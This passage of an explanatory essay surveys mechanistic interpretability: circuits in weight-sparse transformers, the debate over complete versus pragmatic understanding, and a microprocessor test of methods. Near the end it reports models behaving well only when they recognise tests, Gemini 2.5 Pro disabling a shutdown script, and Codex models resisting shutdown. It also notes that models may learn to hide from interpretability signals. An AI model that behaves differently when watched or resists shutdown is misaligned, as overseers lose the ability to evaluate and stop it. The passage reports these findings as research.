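1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key, so the final position attends to the opening mark.
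3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the final position, where it raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

The head's query seems to be the same everywhere. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the query at a constant value across all the training data, which raised the loss by 0.000026. Removing the head's output raised the loss by 0.000147. By this measure, treating the query as constant loses about 18% of the head's contribution, so it is a good approximation but not exact.

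This circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections that its two neurons and two attention channels have to the rest of the network. Only some of its parts have the same meaning throughout the training data. Explaining how the model closes strings therefore does not fully explain every part involved.

### Counting brackets

Another task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. The model detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A later head predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

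This account predicts specific mistakes. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 80 tokens give 0.025, which is lower than one bracket among 20 tokens (0.05). The model should therefore treat long nested lists as flat, and it does. Gao and colleagues could also make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same kind of mistake on long lists. This is better evidence than high performance on the original prompts, because the researchers used the circuit to predict failures before seeing them.

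Even this simple circuit has a parallel copy in a second attention layer, where one head does essentially the same counting and another passes on the first layer's result. To simplify the explanation, the researchers removed the second layer's contribution and strengthened the first layer's signal to make up for it, so the published circuit omits part of the model's mechanism. They checked that the two signals were closely related across the training data, but warn that such rescaling can hide superposition.

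### Smaller circuits at a high cost

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same loss in a dense model. The two models predicted code about equally well. Removing the circuits from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

When Gao and colleagues set more weights to zero in a network of the same size, its circuits shrank but its predictions got worse. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions. However, the researchers have not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

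Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights waste most of that capacity. Better software could help, but the researchers don't expect sparse models of this kind to ever be as efficient as dense ones.

### Linking sparse models to dense ones

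Since the most capable models will probably stay dense, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two models to carry out corresponding computations, with "bridges" that translate activations between them, in both directions, before each attention and MLP layer. Training rewards good text predictions when activations cross from one model to the other partway through.

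They then changed one channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the equivalent change to the dense one. Changing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In a second task, a similar change made it more likely to end a line with a colon, but the effect was weaker. These results show that the sparse model can help researchers find useful directions in the dense one, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. The tests also cover only two tasks in one four-layer model.

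### From circuits to individual weights

Gao and colleagues' models are sparse throughout, so one could try to explain every remaining connection, whatever the input. But the circuits they found still explain only part of what the models do, because they chose each task in advance and interpreted only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They were optimistic that they could have found the quotation circuit from the weights alone. They thought this would be difficult for the bracket circuit, because its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network and the parts they left out of the description have another 1,217.

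*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes a more global approach by trying to explain one weight at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models are interpretable, far more than in dense ones. But one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so explaining the weights individually doesn't explain how they combine.

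## The dispute over whether the parts will add up to the whole

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can explain a large network completely through its parts, and whether anyone needs to. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs would take an account of the whole network, but many practical goals might not.

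Neel Nanda and Lucius Bushnaq were among the 29 people who wrote that review. Since then, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and Bushnaq has helped split all the attention and MLP weights of a small language model into simple pieces.

### The case for building up from circuits

Pieced together from several authors, the optimistic argument is:

1. A network that does well on new inputs must reuse computation instead of storing a separate answer for each case, so it contains shared mechanisms.
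2. Researchers can test a claim about a circuit and reject it if it is wrong.
3. Much of the remaining complexity comes from dividing the network into the wrong units, and better units will reduce it.

Therefore, researchers can build larger and larger accounts out of circuits that have passed their tests.

Sharkey and colleagues call the first premise a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. The bracket-counting circuit is a good example of the second premise, because researchers used it to predict correctly that the model would fail on long lists.

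The third premise is the most uncertain. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) describes a plan to deal with superposition before turning to larger models. Two years later, Sharkey and colleagues accepted that neurons and attention heads are poor units of analysis because both respond to several unrelated things. They also wrote that the methods for finding better units "lack solid theoretical foundations".

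The best evidence for the third premise comes from weight-sparse transformers. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) compares his team's circuits with the one GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. That circuit has 26 heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. The sparse models' circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao hopes researchers can work up to a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, then use the patterns they find in it to build an interpretable GPT-2.

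Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, since his team trained new models instead of explaining an existing one. He also says that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. This is a serious limitation for an account of the whole network, which would have to cover those parts too.

He argues that researchers can at least measure their progress. For example, they can describe when a feature should be active, replace its real activations with ones simulated from that description, and see how much worse the model performs. By the strictest measures of this kind, every existing method scores "precisely zero", so researchers use weaker ones.

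### What "full understanding" could mean

A commenter on Gao's post asked what full understanding would consist of and considered three possibilities:

- **One person can answer any question about the network.** The commenter thinks this is unattainable, because a large network contains far more detail than anyone can hold in mind.
- **A person can answer any question if given enough time.** The person could look up only the relevant parts. But to be certain of the answer, they would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the network that could change it, which brings back all the detail.
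- **A person can give answers that are uncertain but much more reliable than those from other methods.** The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but thinks self-repair and negative heads make it hard in practice. It is also no longer clear why anyone should call this goal ambitious.

The problem with the second possibility has already come up in practice. Six subcomponents seemed to explain why a small model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", but they no longer seemed to when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the worst settings of all the other subcomponents.

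However, the argument rules out only certainty, so a useful global account may still be possible. Engineers can reliably answer questions about programs too long for anyone to hold in mind because the programs consist of modules that affect one another only in known ways, which makes most of the code irrelevant to any one question. Whether researchers can do something similar for networks depends on how far they can ignore the weak connections between circuits. This is why Olah and colleagues thought that interference might determine whether a global analysis is possible.

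Better units have not yet solved the problem. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team reports that larger sparse autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones had left in the error term. The error therefore contains structure as well as noise. The parameter subcomponents of Bushnaq and colleagues also leave part of their model's performance unexplained.

### Can anyone compress a large network into an explanation?

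Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the goal itself is a mistake. Their argument, published by AI Frontiers, has three steps:

1. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can work with should fit into about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
2. If so short an explanation were possible, developers could probably have built a much smaller and more efficient model in the first place.
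3. Any explanation short enough to follow will leave out unusual cases, and these are often where the risks lie.

The first step sets the standard too high. It requires shrinking the model by a factor of a billion, from a terabyte to a kilobyte, but a global account could be a long reference work that people consult a few pages at a time.

The second step is mistaken because a short explanation can describe a mechanism that requires the model to store a lot of information. "The model looks up the country's capital" is short, but a model that works this way still has to store every capital.

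Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, add that a network can be much simpler than one would expect from its number of weights, because the same pattern often recurs. Curve detection in the image classifier InceptionV1 involves more than 50,000 weights, but the researchers who studied it could describe the algorithm in a few sentences.

The third step is harder to answer. Nanda's team has a similar picture of networks. They think a network has some clear structure that drives most of its behaviour, plus a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also matter for performance. In their view, interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure and made little progress on the rest. Hendrycks and Hiscott infer that the field should receive less investment, whereas Nanda's team wants to find out how much researchers can do with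 the clear structure alone.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the field has produced almost nothing useful in more than a decade. Some of their examples have little to do with circuits. Saliency maps, for instance, are meant to highlight the parts of an input that mattered to a decision, but one kind barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network.

A 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, is more relevant. The researchers spent months finding the components involved in a single task, and these components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. But the list omits successes such as modular addition and predates the published work on weight-sparse transformers.

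As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers use it to find patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that studying single components reveals little, because a model often behaves much the same after losing entire layers. But one reason for this is self-repair, which researchers discovered by studying components. The two approaches are also less opposed than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest, since Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as a form of mechanistic interpretability.

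### A test on a microprocessor

Researchers can test methods for explaining complex systems on a system that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. They could record or change any of the simulation's 3,510 transistors. They treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the processor's behaviours.

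First, they broke one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Breaking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were each necessary for two games and 186 for only one. It would be wrong to call any of those 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", because transistors carry out basic operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game.

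Other methods also found real patterns that explained little:

- Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of the five that the researchers examined was directly involved in setting it.
- A method for inferring which regions influence one another got some connections right. But for Pitfall, it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds intermediate results, on the registers, which store values.
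- Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals revealed the processor's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Neither shows how the processor computes.

None of this came close to the explanation engineering students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and activates the parts that carry it out.

### How far the test applies to neural networks

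Kästner and Crook are more optimistic about explaining AI systems than brains, partly because researchers can read every weight and run any experiment on an AI system. But Jonas and Kording could also read and change every part of their simulation, so access alone is not enough to explain a system.

Interpretability researchers have two other advantages that Jonas and Kording said would have helped them. The first is control over what the system computes. Jonas and Kording only watched games start up, which involves many operations at once, whereas patching experiments compare prompts that may differ by a single name. The second is a theory of what to look for. Jonas and Kording could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them, and Fourier analysis gave researchers this kind of theory for modular addition. Researchers can also train networks to be easier to study,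 as Gao's team does.

The microprocessor was the easier case in another respect. Engineers had designed it in modules, so a short, accurate description of it existed before the experiment began. Nobody knows whether such a description exists for a large trained network.

The warning about removing single parts applies most directly to this dispute. For example, the function of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small seemed to be to oppose the right answer until researchers studied the head on ordinary text.

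Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists wouldn't understand the microprocessor with their current approaches, not that it was impossible to understand. Their experiment therefore provides evidence about methods, but little about whether a global account of a network is possible.

### Good local explanations without a global one

Kästner and Crook argue that separate explanations of a system's behaviour don't show how it works as a whole. Their main target is not circuits but tools such as LIME, which estimates how much each feature of an input mattered to one decision. The argument is:

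1. To use an AI system safely when the stakes are high, people need to anticipate how it will behave in new situations, and there are too many of these to test.
2. This requires knowing how the system's parts work together.
3. Tools that each answer a narrow question don't provide this knowledge, even when researchers use many of them.

For example, the image model CLIP can classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing did not reveal this weakness, and a tool that highlighted the label would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

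Kästner and Crook's remedy is to study networks the way biologists study organisms. Researchers would break a function into simpler ones, find the parts that perform them, and rebuild the system to test their explanation. Kästner and Crook's main example is the research on curve detection in InceptionV1, which included all these steps.

But the third premise could also count against circuits. If researchers find circuits one task at a time, they may learn as little about the network's organisation as they would from a collection of LIME results. The curve example covers only the first five layers of InceptionV1, not how the network goes on to classify an image. Kästner and Crook present it as a proof of principle and treat how far a network divides into parts as an empirical question. Their argument is therefore a good reason to look for a network's overall organisation, but it doesn't show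 that researchers will find one they can describe.

A mathematician commenting on Gao's post raised the related possibility that researchers could divide all the relevant inputs into small regions and explain the network's mechanism in each, yet have no single explanation that works for all of them.

In geometry, a description can work for each part of an object but fail for the whole. On any arc of a clock face, we can give every point an angle that changes smoothly along the arc. If we continue all the way round, we return to the starting point with an angle 360 degrees too large, so we can't assign angles smoothly to the whole circle.

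This shows that local explanations need not combine into one, but it doesn't show that this happens in networks. A manageable list of local explanations would also count as a global account if it came with a rule for choosing between them. Researchers have no such rule, even for the groups of prompts that Rai and colleagues formed.

### Whether anyone needs a complete account

The pragmatic position is that researchers should judge an explanation by whether it helps with a task that matters. Nanda's team gives three main reasons:

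1. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. The obstacles include superposition, self-repair, and models that now use tools and produce long chains of reasoning.
2. Partial understanding is already useful.
3. Researchers easily fool themselves about their progress unless they test their ideas on an objective task.

The team's main example for the second reason is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better.

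This shows that an intervention can be useful without a detailed explanation. It is weaker evidence about what the model would normally do, because the direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused some of the misbehaviour itself. Nanda's team thinks this is unlikely but says researchers need to check for it.

The team has also solved a problem without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. However, other researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

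The third reason is the team's own experience. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress largely by how accurately these reproduced a model's activations. They later felt they had learned much more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

Gao replies that a method nobody understands can stop working without warning. He compares pragmatic methods to printing a few values while a program runs, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Another commenter on his post adds that training a model against the signals from an interpretability method rewards it for hiding what the method detects. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and help researchers fix the cause. Both arguments are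 plausible, but they depend on a level of understanding nobody has reached for a large model.

A commenter on the DeepMind post objects that the most important discoveries rarely have a predictable use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda's team accepts that this might be true and wants some researchers to follow their curiosity. The team thinks too many already do, although its members disagree about the right balance.

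The two sides disagree more about what is needed than about what is possible. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In the December 2025 post, Nanda's team is more cautious, saying it can't rule out success and doesn't want ambitious work to stop. Gao accepts that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible" but considers the potential benefit worth the risk. Hendrycks and Hiscott are more pessimistic about what is possible, and agree with Nanda's team that making AI safe does not require a complete mechanistic account.

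How much researchers need to understand depends on what they want to claim. The main mechanisms may be enough to explain why a model usually behaves as it does. To guarantee that it will never do something, researchers also have to account for the messy heuristics that Nanda's team is willing to "ignore/bound". Bounding them means proving a limit on how much harm they can do, which work on compact proofs has shown to be difficult even for tiny networks.
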